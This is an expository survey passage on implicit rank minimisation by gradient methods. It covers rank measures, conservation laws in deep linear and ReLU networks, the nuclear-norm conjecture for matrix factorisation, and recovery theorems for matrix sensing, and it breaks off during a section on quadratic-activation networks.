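# Implicit rank minimisation by gradient methods: the known results for deep linear, homogeneous and two-layer networks

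## Rank, gradient flow and the networks studied

Implicit rank minimisation is the tendency of gradient-based training to arrive at low-rank matrices even though the training objective does not reward low rank. These matrices are the weights of a neural network, or the linear map that several layers of weights compute together. Interest in the subject comes from a puzzle about overparameterised networks, which have more adjustable weights than training examples. Such a network can usually fit its training data perfectly in infinitely many ways. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, points out that most of these solutions predict badly on new data, yet gradient methods tend to find ones that predict well. Since all the solutions have zero loss, the explanation has to lie in the training method rather than the objective.

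Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, with no penalty term in the objective. One possible bias is towards low rank. A 100 × 100 matrix has 10,000 free entries, but 396 numbers are enough to specify one of rank 2, so a bias towards low rank would be a bias towards much simpler maps.

The smallest example with many solutions has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and the single requirement $uv = 1$. The solutions form a hyperbola. Gradient descent with very small steps on the loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$ converges to (1, 1) from the starting point (0.1, 0.1), and to roughly (1.82, 0.55) from (2, 1). Both endpoints give the same function, but in the larger problems below, different zero-loss weights can give different functions, so the starting point and the training method can also affect predictions.

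Gradient descent updates the parameters $\theta$ by $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. Most theorems on implicit rank minimisation concern gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta(t)).$$

Proofs are easier for gradient flow because calculus applies to it directly. Real training uses finite steps, which add other biases, such as one toward flat regions of the loss.

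### Three families of networks

A deep linear network has no activation functions. Its output is

$$f(x) = W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_1 x,$$

and the product $W_L\cdots W_1$ is its end-to-end matrix. Such a network can express only linear maps, but training it is a different problem from fitting a single matrix. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, give a two-line argument. With two or more layers the gradient vanishes when all the weights are zero. If the loss were convex in the weights, the zero map would therefore be optimal, which it almost never is. They also take the hidden layers to be wide enough that the architecture places no cap on the rank. Any low rank in the result then comes from training.

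The standard test problem for these networks is matrix sensing, in which the learner must recover an unknown matrix $W^*$ from a few linear measurements $y_i = \mathrm{tr}(A_i^\top W^*)$, where the matrices $A_i$ are known. Matrix completion is the special case in which each measurement reveals one entry of $W^*$. Razin (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, treats completion as a small prediction task, with the observed entries as the training set and the error on the hidden entries as the test error. Matrix factorisation means learning the unknown matrix as a product $W_2W_1$ of trained factors, which is the same as training a two-layer linear network. With more factors, this is deep matrix factorisation, which Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) studied in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*.

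A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$:

$$f(c\theta; x) = c^L f(\theta; x).$$

Deep linear networks have this property, where $L$ is the number of layers. Networks without bias terms also have it if they use the ReLU activation $\sigma(z) = \max(0,z)$ or leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive constant instead of setting them to zero. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, generally remove this property.

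Two-layer networks have the form

$$f(x) = V\sigma(Wx) = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x),$$

where the row $w_j^\top$ of $W$ holds the incoming weights of hidden neuron $j$ and the column $v_j$ of $V$ its outgoing weights. With a ReLU they are homogeneous of order 2. They are the simplest networks in which a nonlinearity separates the two weight matrices, and several of the sharpest results, positive and negative, concern them.

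### Four measures of rank

Every matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, by factors called singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. Training seldom produces an exact zero, so researchers also use smoother measures. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, which equals $\sum_i\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$. The effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in *The Effective Rank* (2007), is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values.

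For the singular values (10, 1, 0.1), the rank is 3 and the nuclear norm is 11.1. The squares add up to 101.01, and dividing by the largest square, 100, gives a stable rank of 1.01. Dividing the singular values by their sum gives 0.901, 0.090 and 0.009, which have entropy 0.353, so the effective rank is $e^{0.353} \approx 1.42$. Two more matrices show how much these measures can differ.

| Measure | Formula | (10, 1, 0.1) | (3, 3, 0) | 10, then 1 a hundred times |
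|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of $\sigma_i > 0$ | 3 | 2 | 101 |
| Stable rank | $\sum\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$ | 1.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Effective rank | $\exp(-\sum p_i\ln p_i)$ | 1.42 | 2 | 89 |
| Nuclear norm | $\sum\sigma_i$ | 11.1 | 6 | 110 |

The spectrum (3, 3, 0) is simpler than (10, 1, 0.1) by rank and nuclear norm, but more complex by stable rank and effective rank. The last column shows how stable rank and effective rank differ. The stable rank squares the singular values, so a long tail of small ones barely affects it, whereas the tail counts nearly in full in the entropy used for the effective rank. A theorem that bounds the stable rank therefore still allows a great many small nonzero singular values.

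Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the rank, and equals the rank only when all the nonzero singular values are the same. Multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant changes neither the effective rank nor the stable rank. It does change the nuclear norm, which measures magnitude as well as dimension and so becomes uninformative when weights grow without limit.

Rank and nuclear norm can even favour different answers to the same completion problem. Suppose three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known:

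$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2\\ 2 & x\end{pmatrix}.$$

The only completion of rank 1 is $x = 4$, which has nuclear norm 5. The completion with the smallest nuclear norm is $x = 1$, which has rank 2 and singular values 3 and 1, so its nuclear norm is 4. The hypothesis that training prefers low rank is therefore different from the hypothesis that it prefers a small nuclear norm. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), which started the theory, conjectured the second.

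### Which matrix has low rank

Claims about low rank in neural networks can concern a single weight matrix, the end-to-end matrix, or the change in a weight matrix since initialisation. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also discusses low-rank gradients and activations.

The rank of a product never exceeds the rank of any factor, so a linear network with one low-rank layer has a low-rank end-to-end matrix, even if the other layers have full rank. If the network has one output, as in binary classification, the end-to-end matrix is a single row. Its rank is at most 1 regardless of training, so only the ranks of the individual layers are informative.

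The change from initialisation, $W(t) - W(0)$, can have low rank even when $W(t)$ does not. For example, if training adds a rank-1 matrix to a large random initial matrix, the sum still has nearly full rank. Balzano and colleagues show the singular values of this change for the next-to-last layer of four networks: a deep linear network and a small nonlinear one trained on MNIST handwritten digits, and a convolutional network (VGG) and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. In all four, training alters a small share of the singular values and leaves the rest almost unchanged. This is good evidence about updates and helps explain why fine-tuning methods that restrict updates to low rank work at all, but it is weak evidence about the final weights unless the initial weights were so small that the change and the final matrix nearly coincide.

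### Finite limits and limits in direction

With the square loss, $\tfrac12\sum_i\|f(x_i)-y_i\|^2$, a network that can fit the data exactly reaches zero loss at finite weights. The gradient is zero there, and gradient flow normally converges to a finite limit. In some matrix completion problems, however, the loss tends to zero only as the weights go to infinity. When the flow does converge, its limit depends on the initial weights. For linear regression, the limit is the zero-loss solution closest to the initial weights.

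In factorised models, the size of the initial weights also affects the kind of solution that gradient flow finds. Vardi describes the model $f(x) = (u_+\circ u_+ - u_-\circ u_-)^\top x$, where $\circ$ multiplies vectors entry by entry and every entry of $u_+$ and $u_-$ starts at $\alpha$. The initial function is zero for every $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, gradient flow tends to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which favours sparse solutions. As $\alpha$ grows, it tends to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is usually not sparse. Low rank in a matrix is the counterpart of sparsity in a vector, so most low-rank theorems for the square loss assume very small initial weights.

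Classification usually uses an exponentially tailed loss, which decays exponentially as the network classifies an example more confidently. The most common is the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-y_i f(x_i)})$, with labels $y_i = \pm1$. This loss is positive at every finite output. Once a homogeneous network classifies all its training examples correctly, scaling up the parameters lowers the loss further, so no finite minimum exists and the weights grow without bound. Lyu and Li (2019) proved in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that the parameter norm grows only like $(\log t)^{1/L}$.

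Scaling the parameters leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the class depends only on the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$. The parameters converge in direction if their norm grows without bound while this normalised vector tends to a limit. A low-rank theorem in this setting describes the limit direction. Convergence in direction needs proof, since Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the normalised vector circles indefinitely.

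The theorems about limit directions hold from any start that leads to a sufficiently small loss, so they don't need to assume small initialisation. This helps less in practice because convergence can be slow. For a linear classifier, the distance to the limit direction generally shrinks like $1/\log T$ after $T$ steps, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. Vardi cites work on diagonal linear networks in which the initial scale still matters when training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as $10^{-10}$.

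To describe the limit directions one needs the margin. The margin of example $i$ is $q_i(\theta) = y_i f(\theta;x_i)$, positive when the network classifies the example correctly, and the margin of the data set is the smallest of these. Because scaling inflates it, comparisons use the normalised margin $\min_i q_i(\theta)/\|\theta\|^L$. Maximising this quantity over all directions is equivalent to the max-margin problem in parameter space:

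$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_i(\theta)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

A Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of such a problem is a point that meets the first-order conditions for an optimum. Here the conditions are that $\theta$ satisfies every constraint, that $\theta = \sum_i\lambda_i\nabla q_i(\theta)$ for some numbers $\lambda_i\ge0$, and that $\lambda_i = 0$ whenever the margin of example $i$ exceeds 1. At the kink of a ReLU, a generalised gradient replaces the ordinary one. Lyu and Li proved that gradient flow on homogeneous networks tends towards KKT points of this problem. Every KKT point is an optimum for a linear classifier, but for deeper networks it may not be even a local optimum.

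The gap matters for rank. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network has two hidden neurons and one output, and the data are two unit-length inputs in the plane, 100° apart, both labelled +1. If each neuron's incoming weights equal a different input and both outgoing weights are 1, then each neuron responds only to its own input, both margins equal 1, and the KKT conditions hold with $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$. The squared parameter norm is 4 and $W$ has rank 2. A single neuron pointing midway between the inputs also achieves margin 1 on both, with squared norm $2/\cos 50° \approx 3.11$ and a $W$ of rank 1. So a proof that training converges to a KKT point is not enough to show that the rank is low.

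### The conservation law between layers

Gradient flow on a deep linear network preserves a relation between neighbouring layers, and many of the proofs in this field start from it. Write the loss as $\ell(W)$, a function of the end-to-end matrix $W = W_L\cdots W_1$, and let $G = \nabla\ell(W)$. By the chain rule,

$$\dot W_k = -(W_L\cdots W_{k+1})^\top\, G\,(W_{k-1}\cdots W_1)^\top .$$

Multiply this on the right by $W_k^\top$. Then take the same formula for layer $k+1$ and multiply it on the left by $W_{k+1}^\top$. The results are identical:

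$$W_{k+1}^\top\dot W_{k+1} = -(W_L\cdots W_{k+1})^\top\, G\,(W_k\cdots W_1)^\top = \dot W_k W_k^\top .$$

Adding to each side its own transpose turns the left side into the time derivative of $W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}$ and the right side into that of $W_kW_k^\top$. Hence

$$D_k = W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1} - W_kW_k^\top$$

stays constant throughout training, for any data and any differentiable loss on the end-to-end matrix. For two scalar weights it reduces to $u^2 - v^2$, which is what fixed the endpoints in the example with $uv=1$.

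An initialisation is balanced if every $D_k$ is zero. Neighbouring layers then have the same nonzero singular values, and the output directions of one layer line up with the input directions of the next. The inner rotations therefore cancel in the product, and the singular values of the end-to-end matrix are the $L$-th powers of those of each layer. All the layers and the end-to-end matrix have the same rank, though by the smooth measures the product is closer to rank 1 than its factors. For example, ten balanced layers with singular values 1 and 0.5 multiply to a matrix with singular values 1 and about 0.001. Balanced factors can still produce any linear map.

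Without balance, the law limits how far the rank of the layers can fall, because the rank of $D_k$ is at most the sum of the ranks of $W_k$ and $W_{k+1}$. With square layers, a random start almost surely gives $D_k$ full rank, however small the weights, so the two layers cannot both have exactly low rank at any finite time. Low-rank theorems avoid this obstruction by assuming balance, letting the initial scale tend to zero, or describing a limit direction. As the weights diverge, the fixed matrix $D_k$ becomes negligible relative to them, so a limit direction is balanced whatever the start.

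Weight decay, an explicit penalty on the squared norm of the parameters, drives the imbalance to zero. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ adds $-\lambda W_k$ to the flow, so $D_k$ shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) derives this for tensor networks, which include products of matrices.

Finite steps break the conservation law, but usually only slightly. In the scalar example, one step of size $\eta$ with error $r = uv-1$ multiplies $u^2-v^2$ by $1-\eta^2r^2$, so moderate steps push the weights towards balance. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) links this drift to flatter regions of the loss. For stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size $\tau$, *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) bounds the accumulated error after $k$ steps by a multiple of $\tau^2k$, assuming the gradients stay bounded. If the step sizes decay like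 $1/k$, the error stays bounded for all $k$. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) found bounded errors across several modern architectures in full-batch experiments on CIFAR-10 and the text corpus PTB.

ReLU networks retain only part of the law. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights $w$ by $c>0$ and dividing its outgoing weights $v$ by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged. Differentiating the loss with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives $w^\top\nabla_w\mathcal{L} = v^\top\nabla_v\mathcal{L}$, and therefore, under gradient flow,

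$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\|w\|^2-\|v\|^2\right)=0 .$$

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for every hidden neuron of a fully connected network with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, including at points where the activation is not differentiable. The conserved quantities are, up to sign, the diagonal entries of $D_k$. The off-diagonal entries can change because a ReLU between two layers removes the rotation symmetry that a linear network has there.

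Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) proved in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* that these lists are complete for two-layer networks without biases, meaning that gradient flow conserves no other independent quantity across all data sets. With 100 hidden neurons, the linear network has 5,050 independent conserved quantities (when its stacked weight matrices have full rank) and the ReLU network has 100. The ReLU network's 100 quantities constrain the norms of the weight vectors but not the angles between them. For example, if the first layer is the identity matrix and every column of the second is the same unit vector, each neuron is perfectly balanced, yet the first layer has full rank and the second has rank 1.

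## The nuclear norm conjecture for matrix factorisation (2017–2018)

The nuclear norm conjecture grew out of experiments on matrix sensing. Suriya Gunasekar and four colleagues, in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, set out to recover a symmetric $n\times n$ matrix $X^*$ from $m$ measurements $y_i=\langle A_i,X^*\rangle$, where $\langle A,B\rangle=\mathrm{tr}(A^\top B)$ and $m$ is far below $n^2$. They took $X^*$ to be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, wrote their estimate as $X=UU^\top$ and ran gradient descent on $U$ to minimise

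$$f(U)=\sum_{i=1}^m\left(\langle A_i,UU^\top\rangle-y_i\right)^2 .$$

This amounts to training a two-layer linear network whose layers are transposes of each other. If $U$ is $n\times n$, the product $UU^\top$ can be any positive semidefinite matrix, so the factorisation does not limit the rank.

In the main experiment, $n$ was 50, the target had rank 2, and there were 300 random measurements for the 1,275 free entries of a symmetric matrix. Gradient descent, started near zero with small steps, fitted the measurements and came close to the target even at full width. Its solution had almost the smallest nuclear norm consistent with the measurements. The nuclear norm was also low in a run with only 25 measurements, too few to determine any rank-2 matrix, so the bias does not depend on having enough data for recovery.

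The results fit the conjecture less closely on the MovieLens 100k data set, which has about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. Gradient descent on two factors reached a nuclear norm of 8,876, about 6% above the minimum of 8,391, whereas gradient descent on the full matrix reached 20,912. Gunasekar and colleagues also searched for exceptions among 3 × 3 matrices with four known entries. They tried 150,000 combinations of positions and values, discarded those with no positive semidefinite completion, and solved the rest numerically. With small initialisations, numerical error could explain even the largest deviation from the minimum nuclear norm.

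### The conjecture

Write $\mathcal{A}(X)$ for the vector of measurements of $X$, and $\mathcal{A}^*(s)=\sum_i s_iA_i$ for the combination of measurement matrices with weights $s$. Let $r(t)=\mathcal{A}(X(t))-y$ be the vector of residuals. Up to a constant that only rescales time, gradient flow on $U$ is $\dot U=-\mathcal{A}^*(r)U$, so the product follows

$$\dot X=-\mathcal{A}^*(r)X-X\mathcal{A}^*(r).$$

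Let $X_\infty(X_{\text{init}})$ be the limit of this flow from the start $X_{\text{init}}$. The conjecture is that for any full-rank $X_{\text{init}}$, if $\hat X=\lim_{\alpha\to0}X_\infty(\alpha X_{\text{init}})$ exists and satisfies $\mathcal{A}(\hat X)=y$, then

$$\hat X\in\arg\min_{X\succeq0}\|X\|_*\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal{A}(X)=y .$$

The claim assumes convergence and takes time to infinity before taking the initial scale to zero. Placing $X$ in the off-diagonal blocks of a larger symmetric matrix gives the same claim for $X=UV^\top$.

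The nuclear norm of a positive semidefinite matrix is its trace. In the earlier 2 × 2 completion problem, with known entries 1, 2 and 2, requiring the completion to be positive semidefinite forces $x\ge4$, so the rank-1 completion $x=4$ now has the smallest nuclear norm.

If gradient descent on $X$ itself starts from zero and reaches zero loss, it finds the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm. The gradient is always a linear combination of the $A_i$, so $X$ keeps the form $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$, and a zero-loss matrix of this form satisfies the usual conditions for a least-norm solution. In matrix completion, every unobserved entry of this solution is zero. Momentum and conjugate gradients also combine past gradients, so they reach the same solution. With the factorisation, the possible directions of movement depend on the current $X$, so momentum can change the solution.

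### Proof when the measurement matrices commute

Gunasekar and colleagues proved their conjecture for matrices that commute, $A_iA_j=A_jA_i$, and the start $U(0)=\alpha I$. Let $s(t)=-\int_0^t r(\tau)\,d\tau$ be the accumulated residuals, with the sign reversed. Then the flow has the solution

$$X(t)=\alpha^2\,e^{\mathcal{A}^*(s(t))}\,e^{\mathcal{A}^*(s(t))}.$$

We can check this by differentiating. Since $\mathcal{A}^*(\dot s)$ and $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ commute, the derivative of $e^{\mathcal{A}^*(s)}$ is $\mathcal{A}^*(\dot s)e^{\mathcal{A}^*(s)}$. Substituting $\dot s=-r$ gives the flow equation.

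Commuting symmetric matrices share an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$. The solution $X(t)$ keeps this basis throughout, so only its eigenvalues move. Put $\beta=\ln(1/\alpha)$ and $\nu=s(\infty)/\beta$, and let $\mu_k$ be the eigenvalue of $\mathcal{A}^*(\nu)$ on $v_k$. The final eigenvalue of $X$ on $v_k$ is

$$\lambda_k=\alpha^2e^{2\beta\mu_k}=e^{2\beta(\mu_k-1)}=\alpha^{2(1-\mu_k)} .$$

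Now let $\alpha\to0$, so that $\beta\to\infty$. If $\lambda_k$ tends to a positive number, then $\mu_k=1+\ln\lambda_k/(2\beta)$ tends to 1. If $\lambda_k$ tends to zero, it eventually falls below 1, and then $\mu_k<1$.

These are the KKT conditions for nuclear norm minimisation, reached in the limit. The exact conditions are that $\hat X\succeq0$ fits the measurements and that some $\nu$ satisfies $\mathcal{A}^*(\nu)\preceq I$ and $(I-\mathcal{A}^*(\nu))\hat X=0$. In words, no eigenvalue of $\mathcal{A}^*(\nu)$ exceeds 1, and $\hat X$ lives only on eigenvectors where the eigenvalue equals 1. Since the problem is convex, the conditions guarantee an optimum. The approximate version is enough. Suppose every $\mu_k$ is at most $1+\varepsilon$, and let $Z\succeq0$ be any other solution. Then

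$$(1+\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{tr}\,Z\;\ge\;\langle\mathcal{A}^*(\nu),Z\rangle=\nu^\top y=\langle\mathcal{A}^*(\nu),\hat X\rangle=\sum_k\mu_k\lambda_k(\hat X).$$

As $\alpha\to0$, $\varepsilon$ tends to zero and the right side tends to $\mathrm{tr}\,\hat X$, so $Z$ cannot have a smaller trace.

A single measurement shows the effect. Let $A=\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$ and $y=2$, so the diagonal entries of $X$ must satisfy $x_1+2x_2=2$. Gradient descent on $X$ from zero gives $x_1=0.4$, $x_2=0.8$. Under the factorised flow, $x_1=\alpha^2e^{2s}$ and $x_2=\alpha^2e^{4s}$, and with $\alpha=0.01$ the flow stops at about $x_1=0.010$, $x_2=0.995$. The entry with the larger coefficient grows faster and accounts for almost all of the measurement. The limit as $\alpha\to0$, $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, has rank 1 and the smallest possible trace.

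How small must $\alpha$ be? Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, give a bound for the diagonal case, to which every commuting problem reduces after a rotation. They also prove convergence, which the 2017 theorem assumes. If $Q$ is the minimum nuclear norm, the excess over it is at most $\varepsilon Q$ with

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\ln n}{\ln\left(Q/(n\alpha^2)\right)} .$$

For $n=100$ and $Q=1$ this is 50% at $\alpha=10^{-3}$ and still 20% at $\alpha=10^{-6}$, so the guaranteed accuracy improves very slowly as $\alpha$ shrinks.

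Commuting measurements are also rare in practice. Chou and colleagues point out that at most $n$ of them can be linearly independent in an $n\times n$ problem, while even a general rank-1 matrix takes $2n-1$ numbers to specify.

### Where the proof breaks

If the $A_i$ do not commute, $e^{\mathcal{A}^*(s)}$ no longer has the derivative the proof needs, and the order in which the residuals act matters. The solution becomes a time-ordered exponential, which is the limit of a product of exponentials over successive short time intervals. Since $e^Ae^B$ generally differs from $e^{A+B}$, the accumulated residuals $s$ no longer determine $X$.

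A short step of length $\varepsilon$ along $A_1$, then one along $A_2$, then the two steps reversed, produces a net movement of order $\varepsilon^2$ along the commutator $A_1A_2-A_2A_1$, which need not be a combination of the measurement matrices. The extra freedom is large, since even two measurements generally generate every direction this way. The commuting proof works for any residuals that lead to zero loss, so it also covers flows that use a subset of the measurements at each moment. A proof that allows any such residuals cannot extend to general measurement matrices, because sufficiently erratic residuals could drive $X$ towards any positive semidefinite matrix.

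Gunasekar and colleagues expected the actual residuals to vary smoothly enough for the commutator terms to vanish as the initialisation shrinks, and their simulations were consistent with this. The general conjecture was nevertheless disproved in 2020. By then, recovery had already been proved for a large class of measurements that do not commute.

### Recovery under restricted isometry

The class is defined by the restricted isometry property. A set of measurements has this property for rank $q$ with constant $\delta$ if

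$$\left|\,\frac{\|\mathcal{A}(X)\|^2}{m}-\|X\|_F^2\,\right|\le\delta\,\|X\|_F^2$$

for every matrix $X$ of rank at most $q$. With few measurements this cannot hold for all matrices, since some nonzero matrix gives zero in every measurement, but it can hold for all low-rank ones. Random Gaussian measurements have the property with high probability once $m$ exceeds a constant times $qn/\delta^2$. For small enough $\delta$, the true low-rank matrix is then also the solution of minimum nuclear norm, so the conjecture becomes a claim about recovery. Matrix completion lacks the property, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved has rank 1 and gives zero in every measurement.

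Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, proved recovery for gradient descent with finite steps on the square loss. Scale $X^*$ so that its largest singular value is 1, and let $\kappa$ be its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. The factor $U$ is $n\times n$ and starts at $\alpha B$, where $B$ is any orthogonal matrix. For a target of rank $r$, the theorem assumes restricted isometry for rank $4r$ with

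$$\delta\le\frac{c}{\kappa^3\sqrt r\,\log^2n},\qquad \eta\le c\,\delta,\qquad \alpha\le c\min\{\delta\sqrt r\,\kappa,\;1/n\},$$

where $c$ is a small constant and $\eta$ the step size. Then, up to constants,

$$\|U_TU_T^\top-X^*\|_F^2\lesssim\frac{\alpha\sqrt n}{\kappa^2}\quad\text{for every }T\text{ with}\quad\frac{\kappa\log(n/\alpha)}{\eta}\lesssim T\lesssim\frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{n\kappa\alpha}} .$$

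With Gaussian measurements and a fixed condition number, about $nr^2$ measurements suffice, up to logarithmic factors. The stopping window is wide, running from roughly $28/\eta$ to $10{,}000/\eta$ steps for $n=100$, $\kappa=1$ and $\alpha=10^{-10}$, ignoring constants.

The proof is easiest to follow for a rank-1 target $X^*=uu^\top$. It splits $U$ into a signal along $u$, of size $\rho$, and an error $E$ orthogonal to $u$. With unlimited measurements, each step multiplies $\rho$ by about $1+\eta(1-\rho^2)$, and $E$ does not grow. With limited measurements, the gradient is slightly wrong, and $E$ grows at a rate proportional to $\eta\delta$. The signal reaches full size in about $\log(1/\alpha)/\eta$ steps, while $E$ is still small. This simple version leaves an error of order $\delta\log(1/\delta)$. Li and colleagues reduced it to the order of the initial scale by letting the signal subspace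 move with the iterates.

The factorisation matters because the gradient with respect to $U$ contains $U$ as a factor, so directions in which $U$ is tiny receive only tiny updates, even if the measurements are misleading there. In simulations with a rank-1 target and between $5n$ and $35n$ measurements, factorised gradient descent consistently recovered the target. Gradient descent on $X$, with a projection onto positive semidefinite matrices after each step, did much worse. Initialisation also mattered. With rank-5 targets and $\alpha=1$, the training error fell below $10^{-4}$ but the test error stayed near $10^{-1}$.

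Li and colleagues describe this as resolving the conjecture under restricted isometry, which is broadly but not exactly right. The conjecture fixes the measurements, takes training time to infinity and then takes $\alpha$ to zero. The theorem covers only a finite window of time, and the full version of its proof requires $\delta$ to shrink with $\alpha$, so taking $\alpha$ to zero would require more and more measurements.

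### The early phase as a spectral method

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, removed that dependence by analysing the first steps more closely. While $U$ is small, the term $UU^\top$ in the residual is negligible, and gradient descent is nearly linear:

$$U_t\approx(I+\eta M)^tU_0,\qquad M=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m y_iA_i .$$

Repeated multiplication by a fixed matrix is the power method, a standard way to compute leading eigenvectors. Under restricted isometry, $M$ is close enough to $X^*$ that its top $r$ eigenvectors roughly align with those of $X^*$. A common recovery method, spectral initialisation, computes these eigenvectors and starts gradient descent from them. A small random start has much the same effect without a separate computation or knowledge of $r$.

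After this alignment phase, the $r$ aligned directions grow geometrically to the size of the target, which moves the iterates away from the saddle point at zero. In the last phase, the product converges quickly to $X^*$, up to an error set by $\alpha$. The theorem allows any width of at least $r$ and a random Gaussian start. The bound on the final error is proportional to $\alpha^{21/16}$, while the number of steps grows only like $\log(1/\alpha)$, so a start ten times smaller lowers the bound about twentyfold and adds a modest number of steps. Extra width shortens the alignment phase because a wider random start overlaps more with the right directions.

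For a full-width random $U$ and a condition number of 10, the theorem requires the initialisation scale $\alpha$ to be below roughly $10^{-78}$. For an orthogonal initialisation, as in the setting of Li and colleagues, $\alpha$ only has to be inversely proportional to $n$ and to a power of $\kappa$. Ordinary experiments succeed with $\alpha$ around $10^{-2}$ or $10^{-3}$, so the requirement for random initialisation probably comes from the method of proof.

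### Sharper results since

Researchers have since mostly tried to reduce the number of measurements, which grows with the square of the rank in these theorems, whereas nuclear norm minimisation needs only about $rn$. In *Non-convex matrix sensing*, Stöger and Zhu (2024) achieved linear growth in $r$ for factorised gradient descent, but with a spectral start and a factor of exactly the right width. Because that width already fixes the rank, their theorem is about efficient recovery. *Scaled Gradient Descent for Ill-Conditioned Low-Rank Matrix Recovery with Optimal Sampling Complexity* (2026) achieves the same sample size for a variant whose convergence speed doesn't depend on $\kappa$, but does not cover small random starts, which are left to future work.

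Chou and colleagues report a result for an ordinary two-layer linear network, whose separate factors $W_2$ and $W_1$ start as independent small Gaussian matrices. The table lists sample sizes for Gaussian measurements, omitting constants and logarithms, and $\kappa$ is the condition number of $X^*$ throughout.

| Result | Product | Width | Start | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | $UU^\top$ | $n$ | small, orthogonal | $\kappa^6r^2n$ |
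| Stöger and Soltanolkotabi | $UU^\top$ | any, at least $r$ | small, random | $\kappa^4r^2n$ |
| Two-layer result in Chou and colleagues | $W_2W_1$ | $n$ | small, random | $\kappa^6r^2n$ |
| Stöger and Zhu | $UU^\top$ | $r$ | spectral | $\kappa^2rn$ |

According to Chou and colleagues, it is unclear whether recovery from a small initialisation needs the factor $r^2$ or the dependence on $\kappa$, and the case of three or more layers is open. In their experiments with 20 × 20 matrices of rank 2, which have 76 degrees of freedom, networks of depth 3 and 4 succeeded with close to 76 measurements, while networks of depth 2 needed considerably more.

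*Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) adds an explicit penalty on imbalance between the two factors and starts near the target. If the width exceeds the true rank, the error bound falls only like $1/t$ until it reaches the noise level, whereas at the exact width it falls exponentially. The surplus directions cause the slowdown. If $g$ is the squared size of $U$ in such a direction, then roughly $\dot g=-g^2$, so $g$ decays like $1/t$. A small initialisation largely avoids this delay because the surplus directions start close to zero.

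Random noise can undo this advantage. Ma, Liang and Fattahi (2025), in *Implicit Regularization of Infinitesimally-perturbed Gradient Descent Toward Low-dimensional Solutions*, studied random perturbations, the standard remedy for slow progress near saddle points. On a 20 × 20 target of rank 3, perturbed gradient descent recovered the matrix at width 3 but failed at width 4, because the noise also added to the component in the surplus direction. They proved that with arbitrarily small perturbations, gradient descent still escapes the saddles efficiently and recovers the matrix. In their simulations, perturbations of size $10^{-15}$, close to rounding error, were enough.

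### Two-layer networks with quadratic activations

The sensing theorem also reaches one kind of nonlinear network. Let a two-layer network have the activation $\sigma(z)=z^2$, incoming weights $u_1,\dots,u_k$ and all outgoing weights fixed at 1. Then

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^k(u_j^\top x)^2=x^\top UU^\top x=\langle xx^\top,UU^\top\rangle ,$$

where the $u_j$ are the columns of $U$. Each training input $x_i$ therefore acts as a measurement matrix $A_i=x_ix_i^\top$. If a network with $r$ hidden neurons generated the labels, learning it means recovering a matrix of rank $r$.

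These measurements do not satisfy restricted isometry at the sample sizes of interest, even for Gaussian inputs. For the rank-1 matrix $X=x_1x_1^\top/\|x_1\|^2$, which has Frobenius norm 1, the first measurement alone contributes $\|x_1\|^4/m\approx n^2/m$ to the average of the squared measurements, which is far above 1 unless $m$ is of order $n^2$. The gradient also contains an unwanted multiple of the identity, because the average of $\langle xx^\top,X\rangle\,xx^\top$ over Gaussian inputs is $2X+\mathrm{tr}(X)I$.

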